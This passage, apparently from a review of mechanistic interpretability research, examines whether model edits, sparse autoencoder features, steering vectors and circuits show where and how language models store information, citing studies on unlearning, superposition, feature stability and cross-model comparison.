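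Many researchers have reasoned in the opposite direction, inferring where information sits from a successful edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. An earlier method had used probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and added a fixed vector to the output of each. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, editing the chosen heads produced much better answers than editing 16 random heads, which seemed to show that truthfulness was localized in the chosen heads.

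The researchers then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the 16 probed heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning the model for truthfulness, but so did editing many of the random sets. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five also matched the fine-tuned model, though probes had not done well on any of them. The earlier advantage of the probed heads therefore seems to have come from how the researchers chose the vectors.

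Wang and Veitch applied each single-head edit to only one head, but the edit's strength at each moment depended on the outputs of all the heads in that layer, so information from other heads could guide it. This makes the result less surprising, but it still counts against treating a successful edit as proof of where information is located, since the edited head may not have contained that information.

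### A common benchmark

Studies of where information sits use different tasks and measures, so their methods are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has one track for circuits and another for causal variables. The main tests use four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

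The circuit track keeps a circuit and replaces everything outside it with activations from a different input. Its basic measure is faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit).

If the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything replaced and 4 with only the circuit kept, the circuit recovers 3 of the 4 points lost, so its faithfulness is 3/4. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes. One score measures how much a circuit helps the model do the task, and another measures how closely it matches the model's own performance, including its weaknesses. Because both scores concern performance, different circuits for the same task can score equally well.

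The best method overall was a form of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each connection without actually making the swap. The distance between its circuits and the full model, where 0 is perfect, was between 0.00 and 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Making every swap was more exact but did not always work better, perhaps because the effects of single swaps don't add up to the effect of many together. This slower method did very well on GPT-2, but in a separate model trained to contain a known circuit, it ranked the circuit's connections worse than chance. The researchers had to use fewer examples because the method is slow, which may explain part of the failure.

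The causal-variable track scores proposed features mostly by their interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search usually scored highest. Mueller and colleagues also compared neurons with sparse autoencoder units, selecting the relevant ones from each by the same procedure. The autoencoder units were generally no better than neurons and often worse. On questions about which continent a city is in, for example, the average accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B were 75% for distributed alignment search, 68% for neurons and 64% for autoencoder units. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it constructs its features for the variable in question, whereas an autoencoder learns its units without information about which variable researchers will look for. But this does not explain why the autoencoder units did worse than neurons.

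No method convincingly found the carry variable in two-digit addition. Distributed alignment search averaged 54% in Llama, which Mueller and colleagues call only a faint sign of success.

A public competition later in 2025 improved several scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effects changed sign between samples. No method was best on both circuit scores. In the other track, adding non-linear functions to distributed alignment search raised average accuracy in Llama from 75% to about 83% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables the model does not contain, as Sutter and colleagues' experiments with untrained networks suggest. A simpler non-linear method did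 about as well as the most flexible one, but did no better than the original search at finding the carry variable.

Both tracks measure what happens when researchers replace activations during a run. A high score does not show that a change to the weights in the same place would last.

### Removing knowledge for good

Whether a change lasts matters most in unlearning, which means trying to remove particular knowledge, such as someone's phone number, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In the five-unit network, editing e stops the answer "Seattle" but leaves a and b unchanged, so undoing the edit would bring the answer back. Erasing the fact would mean changing a and b, so where a fact is stored could matter more for erasing it than for overriding it.

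Recent studies disagree about whether finding where a network stores information shows what controls its behaviour. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in controlled experiments that no fixed set of parameters has to change for unlearning to work. By contrast, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located vectors in the weights of two language models that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effects while the model was running. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

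In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) suggest that how well an edit removes a fact depends on the method used to choose which components to edit. Techniques such as causal tracing identify components with a large effect on the output, and may select those that extract a fact from the activations after the model has looked it up. If an edit blocks only this extraction, the fact remains in the model and may still be recoverable another way. Guo and colleagues therefore propose editing the MLP layers that perform the lookup.

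All these studies have to estimate where an ordinary model keeps its knowledge. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) instead chose the location themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on a group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. Unlearning methods then had to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

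Boglioni and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a weight from the right set above one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. In the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515 when removing e-mail addresses, even though it suppressed them well. Two methods designed to target particular parts of a model were no more precise. An "oracle" method that was given the weights to change scored 0.915.

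The researchers then trained the models on other people's details to see whether the removed addresses would return. Fewer returned with the oracle than with any other method. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, the best existing method worked as well as the oracle, so lasting removal did not always require precision. The oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, which may account for some of its success.

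The e-mail results are still the best evidence here that knowing where a fact is stored can help to remove it permanently. But they come from models in which researchers had confined the facts to chosen weights, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so locally. In addition, most editing research concerns simple facts, and *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that other kinds of learning may follow different patterns.

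How well unlearning works may also depend on how much the representations of the unwanted knowledge overlap with the model's other representations. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, removing the target knowledge did less damage to the rest of the model when its representations were less entangled. So even an editor who knows exactly which weights hold a fact may be unable to remove it without damaging other knowledge that depends on those weights.

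## Whether one representation can be changed without changing others

The unlearning experiments suggest that removing one piece of knowledge damages others when their representations overlap. Ramsey and colleagues made the stronger claim in 1990 that no part of a distributed network stands for one thing. Researchers can now describe such overlap geometrically and test how much changing one feature disturbs the rest.

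### Superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons because the features' directions may overlap. The smallest example is the one given earlier, with three features in two dimensions at 120 degrees to one another:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87).

Any two have a cosine of −0.5, so adding 1 along a lowers the readings of b and c by 0.5 each.

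The next layer's ReLU can often remove this interference. If only a is active, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. But if b is already active at 1, adding 1 along a lowers the reading of b from 1 to 0.5, and ReLU does not correct the error. If all three features are active at 1, they cancel to (0, 0), the same state as when none is active. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

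Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, build this condition into a measure of interference. They multiply three quantities: the cosine between two directions, the share of inputs on which both features are active, and the average product of their activations on those inputs. If the cosine is −0.5, the features are both active on 2% of inputs and the average product is 4, the interference is

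−0.5 × 0.02 × 4 = −0.04.

Features that are active together on 8% of inputs, with an average product of 1, get the same score. Features that never occur together score zero, however much their directions overlap. A zero score is less reassuring about experiments than about the network's normal operation, because an experimenter who switches on one feature while the other is active creates a combination that the measure assumes never occurs.

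Overlap is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions, but it can be small. With 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of the language model Gemma 2 2B, the typical cosine between features could be as low as about 0.02. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proves for a simplified linear model that the unwanted effect of changing a feature is at most the squared size of the change times the sum of that feature's squared cosines with all the other features. Doubling the change can therefore quadruple this limit. In the three-feature example, a change of 1 gives a limit of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and a change of 2 gives a limit of 2.

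### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap, the neurons are the wrong units to edit. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find better ones. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of units z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each unit has its own direction in the decoder, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its unit's activation, plus a constant. Training minimises

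‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the units' activations times a constant λ. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most units at zero. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the directions a, b and c, and receives the input x = (2, 0). The activations (2, 0, 0) reconstruct x exactly. The activations (3, 1, 1) also do, because the extra contributions cancel, but their penalty is 5λ instead of 2λ. The penalty therefore favours the explanation that only the first feature is present.

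Researchers hoped that each unit would correspond to one concept and that they could change it without changing others. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, states that if an autoencoder captures independent concepts, each concept should have its own units.

### Splitting and absorption

The sparsity penalty does not always favour the units researchers want. In feature splitting, several units share one concept. For example, an autoencoder might have one unit for the past tense in news reports and another for the past tense in stories. Turning off either one would then leave part of the concept in place.

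In feature absorption, a specific unit takes over part of a general one. Suppose a model's activations have a component of 1 along one direction for text about any animal, and also a component of 1 along a perpendicular direction for text about a dog, so that the activations for a dog are (1, 1). An autoencoder could represent them with an "animal" unit and a "dog" unit, both at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But if the "dog" unit points halfway between the two directions, it can represent them alone, with an activation of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. Training will favour the lower penalty. The "animal" unit will then be active for cats but not for dogs, so switching it off will not stop the model from treating a dog as an animal.

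*C²R* (2026) describes a training constraint that reduces both problems without worsening reconstruction. But its autoencoders did only about as well as ordinary ones on a test of whether interventions can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others.

### Meaningful features in random networks

Researchers usually judge a unit by whether someone can describe what activates it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good descriptions are evidence that a network has learned something, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 units, had a larger language model describe them, and scored how well the descriptions predicted which highlighted words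 in new text activated each unit.

In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. Scores fell close to chance in a control where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared, so the test was not simply too easy. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are rare, and that a random network may largely preserve that structure.

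Features in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers, while those in random networks still tended to respond to one or a few specific words. So the experiment does not show that features of trained networks are meaningless, but we cannot tell from an average description score whether they reflect anything the network learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and each autoencoder had the right number of units and the right sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, and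 the fourth recovered 43%. A decent reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features that produced the data.

### Steering one feature and disturbing others

A unit that tracks only one concept may still affect several. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 380,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Most units predicted only one concept, although a concept was typically spread over about ten units.

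The researchers then took the unit most strongly correlated with each value of a concept, such as "positive sentiment", and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They used probes on the model's final layer to measure how much each concept changed. A unit's selectivity is its effect on its own concept divided by the sum of its effects on the others. If a unit shifts positive sentiment by 2 and the other concepts by a total of 4, its selectivity is 0.5.

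Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and how strongly the concepts were correlated in the training data. The side effects together were therefore larger than the intended effect in every setting, though each could still be small. For example, a sentiment unit can disturb eight values of other concepts, so at a selectivity of 0.5 the average side effect is a quarter of the intended effect. The push also took the unit far beyond its normal range, which may have caused some of the side effects.

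When the researchers steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of steering each alone, so interactions between features do not explain the side effects. For example, if one feature raises "science" by 3 and another, meant for sentiment, raises it by 0.5, both together raise it by 3.5. The second feature changes a concept it is not supposed to affect, even though the two features act independently. Mueller and colleagues conclude that finding features in separate subspaces does not show that they have separate effects.

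The difficulty of changing one representation without changing others may come partly from how features are chosen. Researchers typically find a feature by looking for units that are active alongside a behaviour, and then use it to intervene. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that two accounts of how a model responds can fit the same observations but differ on the effect of changes along a direction in which ordinary inputs never vary. A high correlation between a feature and a behaviour is therefore not enough to predict what steering will do.

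Making features closer to perpendicular helps somewhat. Miller and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a penalty on overlap, inserted it in the middle of Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it. They then swapped features for men's names in 30 maths problems, which gave 3,960 combinations of problem, original name and new name. The new name appeared in about 75% of answers, compared with 62% without the penalty, and the model's accuracy at maths hardly changed.

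That accuracy is a weak test of isolation, because the answer to a maths problem does not depend on the person's name. A more direct measure, how much of the original wording survived the swap, rose only from 0.763 to 0.773 with the strongest penalty and fell with weaker ones. The researchers had also adapted the model to use these features, so the result shows that greater separation is possible, but not that ordinary models have it.

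### Tests that demand isolation

*RAVEL* (2024) introduced a benchmark that penalises side effects. Its data cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. According to *AbsTopK* (2025), each type has 400 to 800 examples with four to six attributes, such as a city's country, continent and language. An experimenter might replace part of the model's representation of Paris with the corresponding part for Tokyo. If that part carries only the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

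The cause score is the share of tests in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The final score is the average of the two. Replacing the whole representation would ideally change every attribute, giving a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0, while leaving it unchanged would give 0 and 1. The final score is 0.5 in both cases, so we should compare scores with about 0.5 rather than zero.

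Searching for a particular attribute makes it easier to change that attribute without changing others. For the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues targeted the country attribute of cities in Gemma 2 2B. Replacing the full list of activations succeeded in about half of cases or fewer, while distributed alignment search reached high accuracy in the middle layers. A version of the search can also train for isolation. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) used it on the language of cities in Llama 3.1 8B, with one loss for changing the language and another for preserving five other attributes. A subspace found this way has passed a demanding test, but changing it might still alter an attribute that wasn't checked, such as a city's climate.

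Autoencoder units do less well, and their scores need careful interpretation. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they kept some parts at or near random starting values. In Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained autoencoder scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on RAVEL. A version with fixed random decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, and one with a fixed random encoder scored 0.63. A third version, whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, scored up to 0.78.

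Korznikov and colleagues conclude from these results that successful editing cannot distinguish learned features from random ones. That is too strong for the fully random decoder, whose score exceeded 0.5 by at most about half as much as the trained autoencoder's did. The third version was also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of 0.6, which is large when random directions in this model typically have cosines of about 0.02. Still, an editor can choose among more than 70,000 units, and some combination of them may work even if no unit matches a feature of the model.

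*AdaptiveK* (2025) reports an isolation score of 0.65 for a new kind of autoencoder, better than the alternatives it was compared with but well short of clean separation. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) train a subspace on the model's own answers. If the prompt asks about the attribute they want to change, the target is the model's answer for the other entity. Otherwise, the target is its original answer. On the MIB benchmark, which includes RAVEL, this method did about as well as supervised alignment with the same data and training budget, although it used no ground-truth labels.

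An experiment may fail to isolate an attribute because of how the model represents it, rather than because of a flaw in the method. *RAVEL* acknowledges that a model may not store two attributes separately, in which case no feature could score perfectly. Country and continent are a likely example. If a model infers a city's continent from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia. An experimenter who prevents the second change is overriding that inference, not isolating the country.

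### Belief and reality in one slot

All these tests look for separate representations in separate directions. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a study of how language models keep beliefs apart from facts, suggests another possibility. The study gave models statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models could answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup itself.

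Using distributed alignment search, Steele and colleagues found a small subspace that controlled the answer about Anna's belief. The same subspace controlled answers about reality almost as well, so it was not specific to her belief. In three models, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, a subspace trained on one kind of question had 87–95% as much control over the other kind. The researchers call the subspace a value slot because it holds a colour without marking whose colour it is.

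The slot also held beliefs that the model had to infer. If Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but did not see someone repaint it red, the model concludes that she thinks it is blue. Changing which painter the character saw reversed the answer in about 99% of cases, but hardly affected beliefs that the text stated outright. Although the two kinds of belief arise differently, they end up in largely the same form. In models without instruction tuning, a subspace trained on one kind had 74–97% as much control over answers about the other kind as over answers about the kind it was trained on.

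A second mechanism, at the last position of the question, separated belief from reality. Steele and colleagues took a component of the activations from a different statement, about someone's belief concerning another object of another colour, and inserted it into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. Every time, the model named the colour that the character in the original prompt believed the object to be, rather than the colour from the other statement, which it should have named if the component carried a colour. A matching component for reality had the opposite effect. They call these components routers. Using the belief router in place of the reality router, or the reverse, recovered at most 16% of the effect in the three main models.

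The routers also passed a removal test that many successful swaps fail. When the researchers removed them from ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on questions about belief and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality. Removing random subspaces of the same size made almost no difference. The model therefore seems to use the routers even when nobody intervenes.

The evidence comes from a narrow set of sentence templates, mostly about colours. One of the study's secondary checks on the inserted component also failed in the Qwen models. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by the same three researchers, reports the same arrangement for other contexts, including paintings and hypothetical situations.

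### Distinct in storage or distinct in use

A simplified version of this mechanism helps to show what the shared slot does and does not imply. Let B be the colour Anna believes in and R the real colour, both written in the same numerical code, and let the question set q to 1 if it concerns belief and 0 if it concerns reality:

answer = qB + (1 − q)R.

If B is 5 and R is 2, the answers to the two questions are 5 and 2. Changing B to 7 changes only the first answer, so the two values are separable, although nothing in their code marks one as a belief. A transformer could use the same directions to hold blue at one position in the text and red at another, so an edit could change only one answer even when the values share directions. Steele and colleagues asked the two questions in separate runs, and their transfer result shows that the values have the same form, but not that they are one state.

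Now suppose the network stores only one colour, V, and uses it to answer both questions. Then no edit to V can change one answer alone. An experimenter could still change just one by altering the route from V to that answer, so the two uses of V are causally distinct.

On the interventionist definition, a difference in how a state is read is a causal difference, because changing the router changes the answer. But the answer depends on both the slot and the router, so saying "This state is Anna's belief that the cup is blue" wrongly attributes the effect to the slot alone. It would be more accurate to say that the colour in the slot produces the answer when the router selects belief.

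This kind of distinctness only partly meets Ramsey and colleagues' requirement that a person be able to lose one belief and keep the rest, as when Henry forgets only where his keys are. Since the belief router works across objects, removing it should affect the model's answers about beliefs in general, not just about Anna and the cup. The router distinguishes what someone believes from what is true, but distinguishing one belief from another requires something else, such as a link between each colour and its object.

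Steele and colleagues also found that a probe on the activations at a colour word classified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the statement about belief or the one about reality. The directions that control the answer do not depend on this information, but a researcher relying on probes would have concluded that the model marks its beliefs there.

Steering tests can also miss routers because a router's effect on each word varies between prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes some features as "pointer-like", meaning that they do the same job in each context without always favouring the same words. A belief router makes "blue" more likely in one prompt and "green" in another. Averaging its effects on each word over many prompts could largely cancel them out, even if the router determined the answer every time.

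## Whether a representation keeps its role across inputs, tasks and training runs

An experimenter may change one representation in isolation on one prompt, then find that the same change has a different effect on the next prompt, or that another network trained for the same task has no such representation. Ramsey and colleagues expected the second kind of problem because they thought that networks storing the same information share no property a theory could describe.

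### Steering vectors that sometimes backfire

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more likely. The usual recipe takes pairs of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and averages the differences between their activations:

v = average of (activations with the behaviour − activations without it).

If a network represents the behaviour along one direction and uses that direction the same way on every prompt, adding v should have much the same effect each time.

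Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors on two chat models with 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured how much each vector raised the model's preference for the answer that showed the behaviour the vector was meant to promote. On several sets, the vector lowered that preference for almost half the questions. Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A and others when it was labelled B, although the researchers had randomised the labels. The vectors also tended to work less well when a new instruction in the prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour.

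Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering Llama 2 7B had a positive effect on average but the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across 36 datasets.

Vectors were more reliable when the differences they averaged pointed in similar directions. Suppose three pairs of examples differ by (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average, (2, 0), is close to all three. If the differences are instead (3, 0), (−1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is (1, 0), which points away from the behaviour for the second pair.

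Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) reached a similar result in a larger study, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They divided the squared length of the average difference by the spread of the activations within each group. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the vector steered the model. Researchers can therefore make a reasonable guess about which vectors will work before using them. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that the correlation does not show that better separation causes better steering.

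### Whether the vector or the network is at fault

A vector may fail because it poorly estimates a direction the network uses consistently, or because the network has no such direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai's experiments with artificial data make the first explanation plausible. They built activations from a known direction plus other features, and found that their ratio closely tracked how close the average difference was to the known direction. Braun (2025) favours the second explanation in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, arguing that a single straight direction is too simple to capture some behaviours.

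With 200 or more training examples, Braun and colleagues got almost the same steering vector each time they drew a new sample. But when they changed the style of the training prompts, for instance by adding instructions or worked examples, the cosine similarity between two vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. More data of the same kind would probably not make these vectors more alike. They still steered the model about equally well.

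The network may represent the behaviour the same way each time even if researchers' estimates of that representation vary. For example, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine of only 0.2. If the behaviour depends only on the first coordinate, adding either vector raises that coordinate by 1 and so has the same effect on the behaviour. The other coordinates might reflect the style of the prompts.

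Even a perfect estimate could have unstable effects, because later layers respond differently to the same push on different inputs. Suppose a later part of the network computes

output = h − 2ReLU(h − 3).

Raising h from 1 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 2, but raising h from 4 to 5 lowers it from 2 to 1.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, trace much of the unreliability of steering to later layers, which amplify small changes differently from input to input. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four behaviours. For three of these, the standard steering vector pushed the model the wrong way at most layers.

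### One attention head with different signals

Steering vectors average over prompts, so they can obscure the different ways a network reaches the same answer. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) avoided averaging in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt.

Their method starts from an attention head that attends strongly to some word. It splits the activations the head reads into contributions from earlier components, each along a particular direction. It then calculates how the head's attention would change if the most important contributions were removed one by one, stopping when the attention falls below a threshold. The researchers call the removed contributions "signals".

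When GPT-2 Small has to work out who receives something, one head in layer 9 copies the recipient's name to the output. It does this whether the recipient is named first or second, but it uses different signals to find the name in each case. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the recipient is named second. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labelling procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair". In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the recipient is named first, so that signal would pick out the wrong person. The layer 9 head relies instead on more general cues about parallel and repeated structures. The signals it receives in the two cases point in partly opposite directions.

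The claim "this head copies the recipient's name" holds for both kinds of sentence, while "this head attends to the second name in the pair" holds for only one. This instability comes from the network, not from the choice of vector, although the exact labels are less certain because a language model wrote and checked them. By the researchers' statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a description that worked better than chance.

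Models also differ in which changes of input affect their circuits. GPT-2's circuits fell into two clear groups by the order of the names, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead. In a multilingual model, the same components handled English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences, but some of the signals were language-specific.

Other changes to the input leave representations as they were. In the copying task described earlier, Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped internal states between runs with rare words and runs with common ones, and found the states interchangeable. Word frequency is irrelevant to how a word should be copied, but the order of two names changes which methods will find the recipient. A representation is probably more stable when a new input poses the same problem in different words than when it requires a different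 method.

### Features that depend on a random seed

Researchers have also asked whether training again would produce the same features. Training begins from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different seeds. They paired units across the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the directions for reading the activations and the directions for reconstructing them each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

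In one comparison of autoencoders, only 42% of the units were shared. With a larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, 30% were. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the units in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched units had good descriptions, so a list of interpretable features from a single autoencoder is likely to be incomplete.

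In 2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, but it compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute such results partly to the type of autoencoder. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the sum of their activations were more consistent across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

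Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues repeated the comparison with 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). About 52% of the units reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models and different definitions of a match.

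Removing the units that reappeared damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable units. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable units are active less often. Unstable units were also more likely to respond to surface details, such as punctuation or fragments of words.

The unstable units were not simply noise either, because the subspaces they occupied tended to recur even when the units did not. Suppose one autoencoder uses the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses

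(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

No direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none would count as having reappeared. But both sets are perpendicular axes for the same three-dimensional space, so swapping the whole space would have the same effect whichever set we used. A claim about the space could therefore still hold after a change of seed that would undermine a claim about a single unit.

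All these experiments used the same language model, so the differences between autoencoders are not evidence that the model's own representations are unstable. The type of autoencoder alone had a large effect. On the same layer of GPT-2, autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of their units' activations had at most 0.6% unstable units, although they reconstructed the model's activations less accurately. Training the main type for longer reduced its share of unstable units, but only to about 8%.

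Recurrence also depends on the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable units fell sharply. Recurrence across seeds therefore distinguished a trained network from a random one. Heap and colleagues found that description scores often fail to do this. Recurrence is good evidence that a unit reflects some structure in the activations, but the model may not use that structure, even if it recurs every time.

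### Comparing explanations across networks

Ramsey and colleagues' objection was about separate networks, so retraining an autoencoder cannot answer it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* offers a way to test whether two networks solve a task by the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm.

The method makes several variants of each network by altering components that do not matter to the task. It then takes a version of the first network and checks whether its internal representations are more like those of another version of the same network or those of the second network, allowing for any linear change of coordinates. It repeats the comparison starting from the second network. If the two networks use the same algorithm, a version of the same network should be the closer match only about half the time. With s such matches in n rounds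 of two comparisons each, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If versions of the same network are closer in 130 of 200 comparisons, s/n is 1.3 and the score is 0.7. If they are closer in all 200, the score is 0.

The researchers first tried this on hand-built networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count its entries, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting network and one counting network averaged 0.01.

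All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could not have separated them into groups, but their representations did. Networks with different weights can therefore have more in common than their answers. However, the researchers had designed these networks to share algorithms, so the result does not show how often training produces such groups.

They therefore compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the task of identifying the recipient. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between families. Earlier studies of the models' circuits had found the same division. This division also fits Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 is sensitive to the order of the names and Pythia-160M to the wording. Models in one family have similar designs and training data, so the result shows that models of different sizes can share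 a method, but not that any network trained on the task would learn it.

Intermediate scores are difficult to interpret. GPT-2's ordinary next-word predictions scored 0.48 when compared with its method for identifying parts of speech, about the same as the score for two different sorting algorithms. The test on language models also needs a circuit to identify which components can be safely altered, and a task may have several equally good circuits. The method compares representations without swapping any between the networks, so it provides only indirect evidence that they play the same causal role.

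Attempts to transfer steering methods between models have been less successful. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last, on the theory that later layers add factual knowledge. On a test of truthfulness, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%, made no difference to Llama 3 8B and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 7B from 39% to 37%. The researchers found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to distinguish them.

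The other two methods insert a vector that is supposed to make a model perform a task, such as translation, without examples in the prompt. Their success also varied widely between models. A method can fail in a new model for many reasons, so this variation is weaker evidence about representations than a direct comparison would be. But someone who finds that a state has a causal role in one model still needs to test for that role in another model before assuming it exists there.

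### One representation for many tasks

A representation could also be stable in that one network uses it for several tasks. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) claim to have found a set of such representations in Anthropic's model Claude. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once, such as speech and deliberate reasoning. In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place these representations in a band of intermediate layers.

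*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes how researchers used the Jacobian lens to look for concepts that a model was ready to put into words. Unlike a probe, the lens measures an activation's causal effect on later outputs, but it averages that effect over many contexts. An average can hide large differences between contexts, as it did with steering vectors, so the measurement alone does not establish that a representation does the same thing each time.

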